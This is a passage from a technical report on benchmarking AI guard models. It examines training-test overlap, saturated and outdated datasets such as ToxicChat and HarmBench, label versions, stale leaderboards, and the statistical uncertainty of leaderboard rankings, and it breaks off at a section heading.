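- the test harness, meaning the software that runs the models and scores their output.

The software groups scores by these five conditions and never ranks scores from different groups together. A missing score appears as a dash, so it doesn't lower an average as a zero would. Every score has a source. A warning sign marks known training overlap, as on the page for WildGuard.

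Under these rules, Qwen3Guard's 90.0 and PolyGuard's 87.0 could not appear in the same ranking, because the first combines two label mappings.

The rules are only as reliable as the information in the registry, though. The tables for *Qwen3Guard*, *ShieldGemma* and *gpt-oss-safeguard* all list the dataset revision as "unspecified", so they can match even if the data differ. They also list the same threshold policy, "native-valid", which apparently means each model's default decision to pass or block an item. For Qwen3Guard, the default is strict mode. ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard have no default policy text, and their benchmark tables don't record which text the evaluators used. Since the policy text is not one of the five conditions, the software can treat two scores as comparable even if the models were enforcing different policies.

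The harness condition does guard against a real problem. On OpenAI's moderation set, the registry gives Qwen3Guard an F1 of 0.798 and ShieldGemma 0.769. Qwen's report reverses that order. No size of Qwen3Guard scores above 0.69 there in strict mode, and ShieldGemma 9B, with 0.821, beats every size in either mode. The registry's tables don't list model sizes, so size may explain part of the reversal. A reader who took one model's score from the registry and the other's from Qwen's report could put either model ahead.

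## Overlap between training data and test sets

Even when an evaluator runs every guard model with fixed, published settings, some models can have an advantage because their developers trained them on data from the datasets that make up the average score. Such overlap is common and often legitimate. How much it raises a score depends on the kind of overlap and on the dataset.

### Three kinds of overlap

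- Exact copies: the test items themselves are in the training data, usually because someone collected a public dataset without setting its test items aside.
- Near copies: the training data contains paraphrases, translations or lightly edited versions of test items.
- The training split of the same dataset: the items are different, but they come from the same sources, and the same people labeled them by the same rules.

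Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, measured the effect of each kind on general language models. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on ordinary instruction data, both without leaked benchmark items and with them, repeating each leaked item three times. The table shows the accuracy of both versions on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects.

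| What leaked into training | TruthfulQA: without leak | TruthfulQA: with leak | MMLU: without leak | MMLU: with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.287 | 0.976 | 0.451 | 0.892 |
| Paraphrases | 0.249 | 0.971 | 0.434 | 0.875 |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 0.269 | 0.861 | 0.406 | 0.475 |

Training on paraphrases of test items raised scores about as much as training on exact copies, so removing only verbatim test items from the training data is not enough. Training on other items from the same benchmark added 59 points on TruthfulQA but only seven on MMLU. This is probably because TruthfulQA questions share a trick that a model can learn from examples, while in MMLU the answer to a law question rarely helps with a chemistry question. A model can similarly learn the rules that annotators used to decide what was unsafe in guard model datasets.

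In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by the countermeasure it defeats, and argue that a private test set blocks only one of five routes. Such a test set keeps its items out of the training data in any wording, but if the training data contains many items built in the same way, a model can still do well by recognizing the pattern.

### Who trained on what

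The next table lists well-known guard models trained on four popular datasets, and the leaderboards and papers that use those datasets for testing. Bassani and Sanchez describe the training data of MD-Judge and ToxicChat-T5, and Oblakov and colleagues describe that of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3. For the other models, the information comes from their developers. The list is incomplete because many developers do not publish their training data.

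| Dataset | Guard models that trained on it | Who tests on it |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard, GuardReasoner | Artificial Analysis, Rao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Qwen |
| Aegis or Aegis 2.0 | Llama Guard Defensive and Permissive, GuardReasoner, Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Rao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Qwen, Oblakov and colleagues |
| BeaverTails | MD-Judge, BeaverDam, GuardReasoner | GuardBench, Rao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Qwen, Harsh and colleagues |
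| ToxicChat | MD-Judge, ToxicChat-T5, GuardReasoner | GuardBench, Artificial Analysis, Rao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Qwen, Oblakov and colleagues |

GuardReasoner was trained on all four datasets, and Liu and colleagues also test it on all four. One of them, ToxicChat, accounts for almost all of GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard on prompts. WildGuard has a similar advantage in Artificial Analysis's comparison, where the test split of its own dataset makes up a third of the average.

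Dataset makers publish training splits for developers to train on, so using them breaks no rule. The model may well learn something useful about harmful text, but it also learns the dataset's labeling conventions. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reproduces the harm categories of two of these datasets. Aegis 2.0 has separate categories for profanity, unauthorized advice and text that "needs caution", while WildGuardMix has none of the three. A guard model that learned from Aegis 2.0 to flag swearing would be right on the Aegis test set but might be wrong on others.

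A classifier can learn to recognize the dataset instead of the harm. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The prompts came from 18 datasets. Eleven of these contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognizes one of them can label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

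Fomin measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. AUROC was 0.997 on the test splits of datasets that the classifier had trained on. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on that dataset, AUROC fell to 0.912. For the six datasets with official test splits, leaving the whole dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points.

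Part of this drop may come from unfamiliar attacks rather than reliance on a dataset's quirks, because leaving out a dataset can remove a whole kind of attack from the training data. The classifiers were also simple linear models, so the gap for finished guard models may be larger or smaller. Still, a high score on the test split of a dataset that a model trained on is weak evidence of how it will do on data from other sources.

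### GuardBench with and without ToxicChat

Bassani and Sanchez put an asterisk beside a score if the model was trained on the training split of the dataset used to test it. Three scores in their main results table have asterisks: MD-Judge's on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and ToxicChat-T5's on ToxicChat.

ToxicChat-T5 is the clearest case of overlap. Its developers fine-tuned it on ToxicChat alone, and it is about a tenth the size of MD-Judge. Of the 13 entries in the table, it has the highest F1 on ToxicChat and the lowest average on the other eight mixed prompt sets. We calculated the two columns of averages below from the main results table.

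| | ToxicChat | Other eight mixed sets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat-T5 (trained on ToxicChat) | 0.822 | 0.393 | 0.441 |
| MD-Judge (trained on ToxicChat) | 0.816 | 0.712 | 0.724 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.422 | 0.739 | 0.704 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0.577 | 0.716 | 0.701 |
| General-purpose Mistral with MD-Judge's policy | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.743 |

Without ToxicChat, MD-Judge loses its lead among the dedicated guard models, but dropping the dataset probably overcorrects because it also excludes a real weakness of Llama Guard 2, which has its lowest score on that set. MD-Judge would need 0.633 on ToxicChat to match Llama Guard 2 across all nine sets. The Mistral entry scores 0.671 there without an asterisk, so MD-Judge might have reached 0.633 without training on ToxicChat. If it had also scored 0.671, its lead over Llama Guard 2 would shrink from 0.020 to 0.004 (own calculation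 from the main results table).

Comparing MD-Judge with the Mistral entry also shows roughly what the training added, because MD-Judge is a fine-tuned Mistral model of the same size and both used the same policy here. MD-Judge's F1 is higher than Mistral's by 0.145 on ToxicChat and 0.147 on BeaverTails, the two datasets with an asterisk. On the other eight mixed prompt sets, its largest advantage is 0.034, and on average it trails by 0.039.

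MD-Judge's training helped more widely on conversations. MD-Judge beats the Mistral entry by an average of 0.065 on the seven conversation sets without an asterisk (own calculation from the same table). The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the developer of the Mistral entry had already tuned it to follow instructions.

### The same model trained on two datasets

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix and another on NVIDIA's own Aegis 2.0, then tested each copy on both datasets' test sets. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a label.

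The home advantage on a test set is the F1 of the version trained on that dataset (the home version) minus the F1 of the version trained on the other dataset. Each cell of the next table gives the home version's F1, the other version's F1 and, in brackets, the difference in points (own calculation from the paper's tables of prompt and response scores).

| | WildGuard test set | Aegis 2.0 test set |
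|---|---|---|
| Prompts, all training data | 0.882, 0.834 (+4.8) | 0.857, 0.838 (+1.9) |
| Prompts, 5,000 training samples | 0.869, 0.870 (−0.1) | 0.844, 0.849 (−0.5) |
| Prompts, one-sentence reasoning | 0.886, 0.800 (+8.6) | 0.867, 0.839 (+2.8) |
| Responses, all training data | 0.785, 0.764 (+2.1) | 0.844, 0.770 (+7.4) |
| Responses, 5,000 training samples | 0.777, 0.765 (+1.2) | 0.740, 0.756 (−1.6) |
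| Responses, one-sentence reasoning | 0.755, 0.758 (−0.3) | 0.850, 0.805 (+4.5) |

With all the training data, each version does two to seven points better on its own test set. This is far less than the 59 points Chai and colleagues found on TruthfulQA, but many adjacent models on a leaderboard differ by even less.

It is also enough to change which version scores higher. On the three other prompt sets in the experiment, the two versions are almost tied, averaging 0.836 with WildGuardMix training and 0.839 with Aegis training. Adding WildGuard's test set to the average puts the WildGuardMix version ahead by about a point, while adding the Aegis test set instead puts the Aegis version ahead by 0.7 points (own calculation from the table of prompt scores).

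With only 5,000 training samples, each model loses its advantage on the test set of the dataset it was trained on, but performs no worse overall. On prompts, each scores 1.3 points lower on its own test set than with full training, but higher on the other model's test set and on ToxicChat. Most of what the models learned from the extra data may therefore have been specific to the dataset. The evidence covers only two datasets and one base model, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

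Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, on WildGuardMix without written reasoning. Its F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.883 on WildGuard's test set, but fell from 0.713 to 0.657 on OpenAI's moderation set and from 0.718 to 0.672 on ToxicChat. A version trained with written reasoning improved on all three of these test sets. For the model trained without reasoning, the average over five prompt sets fell by about a point, so a leaderboard that used only WildGuard's test set would have shown a clear improvement in a model that had become slightly worse overall.

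A developer who chooses between training methods by testing on data from the same sources as the training data can make a similar mistake. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish guard model and tried two standard changes to its training. One gave more weight to rarer categories of harm. The other represented each text by the average of all its token vectors instead of the vector of one special token. They validated the model on data from the same pool as the training data, then tested it on an outside set of harmful Polish prompts, *Gadzi Język*. Scores are the mean F1 over five categories of harm.

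| | Validation data | *Gadzi Język* |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.911 | 0.699 |
| More weight for rare categories | 0.914 | 0.656 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.914 | 0.606 |

The order on the outside data is the exact reverse of the order on the validation data. Górski and colleagues conclude that robustness has to be selected for directly.

That advice is sound, but this result supports it only weakly. The validation scores differ by less than 0.3 points. The 95% interval for the original model's outside score runs from 0.493 to 0.797, which includes both of the other scores. One of the five categories has only four positive examples in the set. Górski and colleagues had also picked the original model partly for its results on *Gadzi Język*, which gives it an advantage there. On four other Polish test sets, the version with more weight for rare categories did better on one, worse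 on two and about the same on the fourth. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny gain on validation data is a poor guide to outside performance, but it doesn't show that either change does harm.

### When a lower score does not mean memorization

A guard model that does well on an old test set and badly on a new one may have memorized the old one, but the gap alone does not prove it. Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *GuardNet*. A detector from the company Protect AI had an F1 of 1.000 on the researchers' own set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200. They interpret this as evidence of memorization and a "complete failure to generalize".

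However, the two sets test different things. The first contains prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The second contains plain requests, half of them harmful, and Neves and colleagues measure how many of the harmful ones a model catches. Fomin describes the Protect AI model as a dedicated prompt-injection detector. Such a detector should let through a plain request for help with a crime, because the request contains no injected instruction. The model flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, as expected if it detected almost no injections in the set.

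The score of zero also depends on the threshold. Neves and colleagues report it as the highest F1 over a range of thresholds, but half of the prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667. Their range evidently did not go that low. The detector's AUROC of 0.600 means it ranks harmful requests above harmless ones slightly more often than chance, so it performs poorly but does not fail completely.

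The perfect score is not much evidence of memorization either. A language model wrote the 50 prompts for a private test set, so Protect AI could not have trained on the set itself. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have reproduced publicly known attacks, so the training data could still contain near copies of the test prompts. Finding out whether near copies explain the score would require testing the detector on prompt injections that don't resemble known ones.

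Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that all ten guard models in the study scored lower on newly written prompts than on public ones. But 93% of the new prompts are unsafe, compared with roughly 60% of the public ones, so a guard model that misses many unsafe prompts would be less accurate on the new set even if it had memorized none of the public prompts.

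### What overlap checks can find

A developer who has the training data can search it for test items. Górski and colleagues did this for six Polish test sets, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. They found 899 of the 900 items of one set, PL-Guard, in their training data, because they had included its test split among their training sources. Their model would have scored an F1 of 0.997 on PL-Guard for detecting unsafe text. They excluded PL-Guard from their results, and for two other sets they removed the overlapping items and tested on the rest.

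A search for exact matches can miss training prompts that closely resemble test prompts. The search found none of the 520 *Gadzi Język* prompts in the training data, but Górski and colleagues had written synthetic training prompts in the style of that set. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding searches for approximate matches.

Oblakov and colleagues found that their training data overlapped with at least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 prompts in their comparison and 3.2% of ToxicChat. Their training data includes translated datasets, but they searched for overlap within one language at a time, so they would have missed an English test item that was in the training data only in Russian.

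Overlap does not guarantee a high score. Despite the 21.3% overlap, the model scores 0.82 on the Aegis 2.0 prompts, lower than ten of the other 14 models in the same table. Nemotron Safety Guard v3, whose training data comes partly from Aegis 2.0, scores highest on these prompts at 0.87 but ranks only ninth overall. Its lead on the Aegis prompts is just 0.01, so even a small benefit from training on Aegis data could account for it.

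Outsiders usually cannot search the training data. Chai and colleagues call such checks infeasible for most open models, because the weights are public but the training data isn't. One alternative is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behavior to estimate whether it was trained on a particular item. An evaluator could use it to remove suspected items from a test set, but any leaked items it misses will still inflate the score.

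Suppose that 30 of 100 test items leaked into the training data, and a detection method finds 24 of them with no false alarms. If the evaluator removes those 24, six of the remaining 76 items, or about 8%, are leaked. Removing items also changes the test set, so the new score is not comparable with older ones. For closed models, Angulo and colleagues write that probing from outside cannot establish that the training data and test set did not overlap.

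Leaderboards can at least flag known cases of overlap, as Mozilla.ai's registry does. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* gives the example of a detector from the company deepset, tested on a prompt-injection dataset that deepset had used to train it. With the flag, readers can discount that score and still use the model's other results.

A score without a flag may still be affected by overlap. In GuardBench, ToxiGen HateBERT and ToxiGen RoBERTa have no asterisk on their ToxiGen scores, although Bassani and Sanchez say that both models were fine-tuned on that dataset. ToxiGen HateBERT has the third-highest ToxiGen score in the main comparison. In the table by Oblakov and colleagues, only their own model and Nemotron Safety Guard v3 are marked for overlap. The other 13 models may have just as much, but Oblakov and colleagues could search only their own training data. Readers who discount only the flagged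 scores therefore penalize developers for being open about their data.

Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer. For guard models, this would separate three cases that now all appear as a blank cell: the developer searched for overlap and found none, nobody searched, or nobody outside the company can search. A report of no overlap should also name the search method, because an exact-match search misses paraphrases and translations.

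## Old and saturated test sets

A public test set can lose value even if no developer trains on it. People may stop using AI systems in the way its prompts assume, or most guard models may start scoring near the maximum on it. A leaderboard can also go out of date if its maintainers stop adding models. These problems don't always occur together, and some of the oldest test sets still separate models well.

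### How old the datasets are

In 2026, developers still test new guard models on datasets from 2020 to 2024. *HaloGuard 2.0*, a November 2026 paper on a guard model that checks responses, uses HarmBench, BeaverTails, WildGuardTest and responses to XSTest prompts. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses OpenAI's moderation set. Artificial Analysis uses WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Harsh and colleagues take most of their items from RealToxicityPrompts.

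| Dataset | Year | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2020 | text from online discussions, split into an opening and a continuation |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 2022 | 1,680 texts that OpenAI released with labels for eight kinds of harm |
| ToxicChat | 2023 | messages that users typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna |
| XSTest | 2023 | 450 short prompts written by researchers |
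| BeaverTails | 2023 | questions with answers, labeled by kind of harm |
| HarmBench | 2024 | harmful requests for testing attacks on chat models |
| WildGuardTest | 2024 | 1,725 prompts with responses, partly synthetic |

The first two are older than ChatGPT. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) already argued that RealToxicityPrompts suits older models that continue a text but does not represent how people use models that follow instructions.

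The labels in RealToxicityPrompts are also old. They come from Google's Perspective API, which scored the texts before September 2020. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the texts in February 2023 with the version of Perspective then available. The number of toxic openings fell by 49%, from about 22,000 to 11,000. Harsh and colleagues define an unsafe item differently, so their count of unsafe items would not fall by exactly half. But lower scores have much the same effect as a higher threshold, and raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reversed the F1 order of their five models with the highest recall. Newer Perspective scores might therefore change their F1 ranking even if the texts and guard models stayed the same.

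ToxicChat is closer to real use, but Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew it from only two weeks of traffic, March 30 to April 12, 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation, and more than 99% of the data is in English. They acknowledge that data from busier services such as ChatGPT would have better reflected the range of users and languages, but they had no access to it. A guard model's score on ToxicChat is weak evidence of how well it handles long conversations or AI agents that use software tools.

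### How saturation affects the ranking

Qwen's table of F1 scores on English prompts includes two sets on which most models score 97 or more, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts. The next table shows how the average changes without them. It omits Qwen3Guard because that model's published average uses the better of two modes on each set. The last column and the ranks in brackets were calculated for this report from Qwen's table.

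| | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench prompts | Average of all seven sets | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 100.0 | 98.7 | 87.0 (1) | 82.1 (1) |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 98.9 | 85.8 (2) | 80.4 (3) |
| NemoGuard | 98.5 | 75.2 | 82.9 (3) | 81.3 (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 79.4 (4) | 71.5 (4) |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 98.0 | 97.2 | 75.9 (5) | 67.2 (7) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83.7 | 60.6 | 70.4 (6) | 69.7 (5=) |
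| ShieldGemma 27B | 84.4 | 57.3 | 70.0 (7) | 69.7 (5=) |

Without the two sets, NemoGuard passes WildGuard, and both ShieldGemma models pass Llama Guard 4.

SimpleSafetyTests has almost no influence on the order. It contains 100 prompts, all unsafe, so each F1 score can be converted into a number of misses. PolyGuard missed none, WildGuard missed one, NemoGuard missed three and Llama Guard 4 missed four. Dropping this set alone changes no ranks (own calculation from the same table).

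Dropping only HarmBench from the average puts NemoGuard ahead of WildGuard. Four of the seven models are nearly tied at the top of HarmBench, so it can't be used to rank them, but it can still identify weak models. NemoGuard, with an F1 of 75.2, missed about 40% of the prompts, and ShieldGemma 27B missed about 60% (own calculation from the same table). An average that excludes HarmBench doesn't reflect this serious gap in NemoGuard. A leaderboard could instead require a minimum score on HarmBench and leave it out of the average.

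The five-set average doesn't show which of the two models is better either. NemoGuard leads by only 0.9 points, and the models' own developers made three of the five sets. NVIDIA made both Aegis sets, and Ai2 made WildGuardTest. On the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, NemoGuard averages 78.3 and WildGuard 71.5 (own calculation from the same table).

Whether a set is saturated also depends on the task. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyzes results from HELM Safety, a benchmark that tests whether chat models respond safely. The saturated datasets in HELM Safety have pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94, but HarmBench has a pass rate of only 0.67. Most guard models are evidently better at recognizing HarmBench requests as harmful than chat models are at responding to them safely.

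### Which old sets still separate newer models

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on old and new test sets in October 2026. Seven are general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and eight are guard models. All of them accept text, images and audio, and most also accept video. The next table covers seven of the text sets. Its last three columns were calculated for this report from the paper's table of results by data source.

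| Dataset | Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | Models within 0.05 of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | F1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 14 |
| JailbreakBench | recall | 0.38 | 1.00 | 13 |
| HarmBench | recall | 0.47 | 1.00 | 9 |
| WildGuard's data | F1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 9 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | F1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | F1 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 6 |
| ToxicChat | F1 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1 |

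BeaverTails and JailbreakBench, a 2024 set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, hardly separate most of these models. ToxicChat separates them best, although it is older than four of the other six sets. However, the model that scored 0.84 on ToxicChat has an advantage because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on other data from their benchmark. It scored 0.77 before this training. Without the three models they fine-tuned, three of the remaining 12 are within 0.05 of the best ToxicChat score (own calculation from the same table).

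The results also show that a high score on a saturated set can mean little. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, catches 97% of HarmBench and has an F1 of 0.90 on BeaverTails. But it flags 62% of the harmless questions in TruthfulQA, and it flagged every prompt whose text Wang and colleagues had replaced with meaningless placeholder words.

CipherChat, a 2024 test set that hides harmful requests in Morse code and other encodings, separates the models almost completely. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches every request, while five models, four of them guard models, catch none. A leaderboard that dropped old test sets would lose this information.

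Wrong or debatable labels can also stop a test set from separating good models, even when scores are still well below the maximum. In a trial on 720 ToxicChat prompts, Lin and colleagues' annotators agreed on 96.11% of labels, and 7.22% of the prompts were toxic. Agreement was high partly because most prompts are obviously harmless. If 96.11% is the average agreement between two annotators, and each marked 7.22% of prompts as toxic, one annotator's labels would have an F1 of about 0.73 when scored against the other's (own calculation). The final labels should be more reliable, because the annotators discussed their disagreements. Still, some of the difference between a guard model with an F1 of 0.80 and one with 0.84 may reflect how well each has learned these annotators' judgment of borderline cases.

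### Two versions of ToxicChat

ToxicChat exists in two versions, 1123 from November 2023 and 0124 from January 2024. Many papers and leaderboards don't state which one they use.

The published counts suggest that the new version changed labels and kept nearly all the prompts. Lin and colleagues originally reported 10,166 prompts, 7.10% of them toxic and 1.75% jailbreaks. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) doesn't say which version it used, but its test split has 362 toxic prompts, the same number that *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* gives for version 0124. The counts in the 2024 paper add up to 10,165 prompts, 7.34% of them toxic and 2.01% jailbreaks (own calculation from the paper's dataset description). That is about two dozen more toxic labels and two dozen more jailbreak labels than in the original. More labels than that may have changed, because changes in opposite directions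 cancel out.

Published scores differ more than these small changes would suggest. The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. *GradSafe* (2024) reported the scores for version 1123, and *Toxicity Detection for Free* reported those for what appears to be version 0124.

| | Version 1123 | Probably version 0124 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.701 |
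| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.604 | 0.631 |

Llama Guard's lead grows from three points to seven. The new labels may explain only part of this increase, because the two papers derive the models' scores differently. *GradSafe* uses the probability that Llama Guard outputs "unsafe", while *Toxicity Detection for Free* uses the difference between its raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". Running one model with the same settings on both versions would isolate the effect of the labels.

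F1 can vary far more. OpenAI's service has an F1 of 0.206 on ToxicChat in the original paper, but 0.614 in the *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* from LMSYS, the group behind the dataset. The second result used revised labels, a version of the service updated on January 25, 2024, and a threshold that LMSYS set to 0.02. The threshold is probably the main reason for the increase, since recall rose from 11.7% to 69.9% while precision fell from 84.3% to 54.8%, as one would expect if the service flagged many more prompts.

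Evaluators also differ in how much of the test split they use. The full split has 5,083 prompts, but people labeled only 2,853 of them. Perspective had scored the other 2,230 as very unlikely to be toxic, so Lin and colleagues treated them as safe. Both the full split and the smaller, human-labeled part contain the same 362 unsafe prompts, so the extra prompts can add false positives but no correct detections. A guard model's F1 on the full split can therefore equal but never exceed its F1 on the smaller part. Artificial Analysis uses the full split, and Liu and colleagues used the smaller part for GuardReasoner.

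### Leaderboards that stop adding models

In October 2025, GuardBench's live board ranked 15 models: six of IBM's Granite Guardian models, four versions of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of Llama Guard retrained by NVIDIA, two of Google's ShieldGemma models, and MD-Judge. As of March 2026, the board's files in Hugging Face's *guardbench-leaderboard* had last changed in about July 2025, according to the file history. That history tracks the software, so it doesn't show exactly when the maintainers last added results.

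The top of the GuardBench leaderboard appears to have hardly changed after its launch in 2025. IBM Research reported at launch that the four NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored 82%, 80%, 78% and 76%. In October, those scores were the same and IBM still held the other six places. Granite Guardian 3.1 led the October copy of the leaderboard, but by 2026 Artificial Analysis was testing version 4.1.

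One reason may be that developers cannot add results themselves. According to GuardBench's page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, they have to contact the maintainers, who must then spend time on each new entry. The software is public, though, so anyone can run GuardBench on a newer model.

A leaderboard that no longer adds models can still soundly compare the models it lists. But a buyer who sees "first on GuardBench" in an advertisement needs to know when the leaderboard last accepted entries, because a model stays first indefinitely if no new models can enter.

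### Keeping old sets or replacing them

The main reason to keep an old test set is to compare models over time, which works only if the prompts, labels and scoring stay the same. In January 2024, ToxicChat-T5 had an F1 of 0.822 on version 0124 of ToxicChat, while the best model in *Omni-UBench* has 0.84. These scores aren't directly comparable, so the small gap between them doesn't establish that there was little progress in almost three years. ToxicChat-T5 had the advantage of training on the same dataset, and *Omni-UBench* doesn't name its version of ToxicChat and relabels some of the data in its benchmark. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same copy.

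New or private prompts can reveal weaknesses that the old test sets miss. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The new prompts hide the harmful request in a longer context more often than the public ones do. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it was 57.2 points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy dropped by only 6.5 points.

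The higher unsafe share of the new prompts may explain part of these drops, but the results are useful to deployers even if the models memorized nothing. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B labeled only 24.1% of the new prompts correctly. Since 93% of those prompts are unsafe, it caught at most about 26% of the unsafe ones (own calculation from Young's accuracy figures and the unsafe share).

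Writing and labeling new prompts is expensive. Lin and colleagues call annotation "highly costly" because the material is sensitive and requires annotators they can trust. They did the annotation themselves and used Perspective to avoid labeling about 45% of the data by hand (own calculation from their prompt counts). A private test set also doesn't stay entirely private if the evaluator runs it on a closed model through an API, because the model's developer receives every prompt.

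Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes or bias. They could not have compared the two versions of ToxicChat if the data and counts had been private. The risk is greater when the owner of a private test set also sells or develops a guard model. HiveTrace's own model, for example, gained two places from its developers' in-house test sets.

Leaderboard maintainers can reduce these problems by keeping the old set under a fixed version name and adding a new private set with its own column. If they run some older models on both sets, readers can tell whether a lower score comes from harder prompts or a weaker model. Maintainers could also publish the private prompts and labels once a newer set replaces them. Outsiders could then check the old results, though only after buyers had relied on those results.

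## Testing whether a lead survives other datasets and ranking rules

Two guard models can score so close together on a leaderboard that chance decides which one leads. The order can depend on which items each dataset happens to contain and on which datasets the leaderboard happens to include. Using larger datasets reduces only the effect of chance in the choice of items.

### How much depends on the items

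GuardBench's smallest English prompt set, I-Controversial, has 40 prompts, all unsafe. MD-Judge catches 36 of them, a recall of 0.90. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between samples of the same size. For a recall of $r$ on $n$ unsafe items, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

MD-Judge's recall on I-Controversial has a standard error of 0.047 and a 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.96 (own calculation from the GuardBench main results table). Llama Guard Defensive has a recall of 0.975 on the same set because it caught three more prompts than MD-Judge.

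ToxicChat, the largest English prompt set, has 5,083 items, but they provide less evidence than that number suggests. F1 ignores true negatives, so the only items that count are the $m = TP + FP + FN$ that are unsafe, flagged or both. The fraction of these that are true positives is an ordinary proportion, and converting its standard error into F1 gives approximately

$$SE(F_1) \approx (2-F_1)\sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)}{2m}}$$

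MD-Judge has an F1 of 0.816 on ToxicChat, where 362 of the 5,083 prompts are unsafe. If its precision and recall are about equal, $m$, the number of prompts that are unsafe or flagged as unsafe, is roughly 430, and the standard error of its F1 is 0.016 (own calculation from the GuardBench main results table). This is three times the standard error from treating F1 as a share of all 5,083 prompts, but a third of the standard error on I-Controversial.

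### How much depends on the datasets

On GuardBench's nine mixed prompt sets, MD-Judge's average F1 is 0.020 higher than Llama Guard 2's. The next table shows where that lead comes from. The F1 scores are as published in GuardBench's main results table, and the last two columns are this report's calculations from that table.

| Dataset | MD-Judge | Llama Guard 2 | Difference | MD-Judge's average lead without this set |
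|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.816 | 0.422 | +0.394 | −0.026 |
| ToxiGen | 0.821 | 0.673 | +0.148 | +0.004 |
| Hatemoji Check | 0.869 | 0.788 | +0.081 | +0.013 |
| DynaHate | 0.788 | 0.766 | +0.022 | +0.020 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.774 | 0.761 | +0.013 | +0.021 |
| HateCheck | 0.921 | 0.945 | −0.024 | +0.026 |
| XSTest | 0.858 | 0.891 | −0.033 | +0.027 |
| SafeText | 0.425 | 0.579 | −0.154 | +0.042 |
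| I-Physical-Safety | 0.243 | 0.507 | −0.264 | +0.056 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.186 across the nine datasets, which gives the lead of 0.020 a standard error of 0.062, about three times its size. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.12 to +0.16. If the differences kept this spread, a lead of 0.020 would be statistically significant only with about 320 datasets (own calculation from the table above).

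Chance in which prompts each dataset includes explains very little of this. If the two models' errors are independent and each model has about equal precision and recall, sampling of prompts alone gives the lead a standard error of about 0.010 (own calculation from the GuardBench results and dataset sizes). So MD-Judge probably is slightly better on prompts like those in these nine datasets, with each dataset weighted equally, but its chance of being better on nine other datasets is close to 50%.

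Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out how the two kinds of luck add up on leaderboards for AI agents. Reduced to the terms that matter here, their formula for the error variance of an average over $D$ datasets with $n$ items each is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{datasets}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{D\,n}$$

The first variance measures how much a model's relative advantage varies across datasets, and the second measures the noise from individual items. Adding items shrinks only the second term, while adding datasets shrinks both.

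Hardy and colleagues measure reliability as the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. They project that, with a fixed number of tasks, reliability would rise from 0.44 to 0.75 if the tasks came from nine agent benchmarks instead of one, assuming the benchmarks are about equally informative. They studied only agents built on language models, so these figures do not apply to guard models, although the reasoning behind the projection does.

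### What a random sample of datasets assumes

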